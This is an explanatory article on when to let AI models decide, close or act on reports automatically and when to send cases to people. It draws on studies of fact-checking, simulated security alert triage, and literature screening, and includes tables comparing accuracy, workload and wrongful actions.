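When people decided every case, showing them the AI's assessment raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. If the AI had decided every case, it would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than people who saw its exact percentages.

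The time saved matters even more for triage. In an hour, one person could get through about 80 statements if they decided all of them with the exact percentages in view, or about 225 if the AI decided the cases it was confident about and gave no individual assessment of the others.

Three levels worked as well as exact percentages, which is encouraging for tiered labels. But the levels appeared as 24, 57 or 81 per cent, so the result may not hold for tiers shown as words or colours.

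Clearer labels would probably not have helped much. The researchers estimate that people's main mistake was to trust their own information too much. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their tendency to give the AI's information too little weight.

The cut-offs treat both kinds of error as equally bad. Just below the lower cut-off, the AI classifies statements as false even though nearly a third of them are true. A security team that copied this cut-off would close alerts that have almost a one-in-three chance of being attacks. The method can weight the errors differently, but the designer would then have to estimate V again. Participants judged one statement at a time, with no deadline and with feedback on every answer.

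Agarwal and colleagues also calculated results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the web. Alone, it was right 86.4 per cent of the time. The best division of statements between the model and people would raise accuracy to 86.7 per cent, with people deciding 14 per cent of the statements. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's percentages, accuracy would be 83.0 per cent. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's percentages as they did to the old one's.

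### Automatic response in a simulated network

Canale also simulated what happens when a program acts on a language model's verdicts. In one version, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, the program isolated an account or machine when the model labelled an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed alerts labelled benign, and sent the rest to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic action |
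|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | 0 | 16, of which 2 wrongful |

A wrongful action might isolate an engineer who is fixing an urgent fault. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced wrongful actions only from 2 to 1.3 a day.

The reviewers were simulated and had as much time as they needed. At four minutes each, 76 reviews take about five hours. Of the 114 alerts in the test, 65 concerned an attack, so a person taking alerts in random order would have to review at least 20 a day to contain 17 attacks. If that person had time for only 15 a day, automatic action would contain more attacks than the person would.

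Automatic closing probably explains much of the gap between 32 and 17. The system had raised alerts on 39 of the 73 attacks. In a related test on the same alerts, letting a model close the ones it labelled benign cut false alarms from 33 a day to about three. But Google's small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks, and Gemini 4 did so for 12.

A fixed rule that sends the riskiest alerts to people regardless of the model's verdict reduced these losses. In three simulations of a system with such a rule and better detection, the rule sent 102 of the 127 detected attacks to people. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

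A program can also investigate more thoroughly before it closes an alert than before it sends one to an analyst. Tsegai and colleagues' system, AIDA, made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before passing one on. Each alert cost about 11 cents to process.

### Screening papers by score

Researchers who review scientific literature also have to sort thousands of abstracts. *WHICH ARTICLES STILL NEED HUMAN EYES?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Dhas, Govindarajaperumal and colleagues, describes a test of a tool that scores each article's relevance from 0 to 10. Across three reviews with 7,557 articles, people who checked only those scoring 10 would read 14 per cent of all the articles on average, and the final decisions would be 94 per cent accurate. Checking scores from 7 to 10 would raise accuracy to at least 99 per cent but require people to read 60 per cent of the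 articles.

All four authors work for MadeAi, which makes the tool, and one is its chief marketing officer. They also report accuracy instead of the share of relevant articles found. If 5 per cent of articles are relevant, a program that rejects every article is 95 per cent accurate. People check only the articles with high scores, so they would never find a relevant article with a low score.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared two human workflows with two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 1,131 records. Each kept between 42 and 45 per cent of the records. Each found 82 to 83 per cent of the 316 known to be eligible, and so missed about one in six. The study advises against letting models exclude records on their own.

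### Arguments against hiding and closing

If nobody reads hidden reports, nobody finds out how many of them are true. A program can avoid this by sending people a random sample of the hidden reports, provided that it keeps them and somebody has time to look. *APHRODITE* describes an early classifier of alerts, by Pietraszek, that regularly sent such samples.

Audits need large samples when true reports are rare. *SciLitBench* (2026) describes a screening system that rejected 36,816 records, of which researchers checked 500 by hand. Even if a sample of that size contains no relevant records, up to about 220 of the rejected records (0.6 per cent) could be relevant, compared with 1,767 that the system helped to find.

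The insurance analyst could use the 20 spare minutes to read five closed reports a night. After 30 nights, these 150 reports should include about three true ones if the bottom tier's 2 per cent figure is right, and about nine if the real figure is 6 per cent.

People seldom reverse a decision to hide alerts. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Its maintainers added exclusions, which stop a rule from raising alerts in certain circumstances, 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long whether or not another rule covered the same type of attack. These figures don't show that the exclusions were mistakes, because a good exclusion should last.

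A fixed threshold also sets the same trade-off for everyone. A bank may want to see even reports with a 5 per cent chance of being true, while a small school could not cope with so many. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool for screening papers that lets each user set the threshold. This solves the problem, but users must again understand the score.

When only uncertain cases go to people, confident errors never reach them. Some small models that Canale trained gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, so requiring that level before closing an alert had no effect. One of them missed 15 of the 25 attacks it had to classify. AIDA missed one attack on its second test network because its search returned only the original alert, and all three agents reached the same conclusion from that incomplete evidence.

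Hiding reports based on their individual likelihoods can also hide a strong combined case. A 50 per cent threshold would hide two independent "unlikely" reports of the payroll theft, even though together they make the theft likely.

### Choosing by cost and workload

Automatic action is most useful when people have very little time. In the table, either the insurance analyst works down a sorted list of all 120 reports, or the program acts on the ten "likely" ones and the analyst works down the rest. Three of the program's ten actions are wrongful in every row. The last column shows how bad a miss must be, compared with a wrongful action, for automatic action to be worthwhile.

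| Analyst's time | Reports read | True reports acted on, sorted list | True reports acted on, with automatic action | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 7 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 0.7 times |
| 1 hour | 15 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 1.9 times |
| 2 hours | 30 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 15 times |
| 8 hours | 120 | 12 | 12 | Never worthwhile |

Asking an employee to reset a password does little harm if the report is false, so a program could do that automatically even when the analyst has two hours. Disconnecting a payment server could do more harm than missing several events, so a person should probably read the report before a program does that. If an attack does more damage every minute, as when somebody is copying a database, containing it faster can justify automatic action even when there are enough staff to read the reports.

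Closing reports in the bottom tier makes sense if each report interrupts somebody or if staff would otherwise have to process them all. In a sorted queue that people can leave unfinished, it is better to keep those reports at the bottom, where an analyst can still search them when a related report arrives.

Sending people only the uncertain cases works if they can find evidence the program lacks. The fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which may be why the fact-checkers did better on the statements where its confidence was low. Analysts who see only the log file the program has already read may do no better than it did, and their time would then be better spent on reports they can check against another source.
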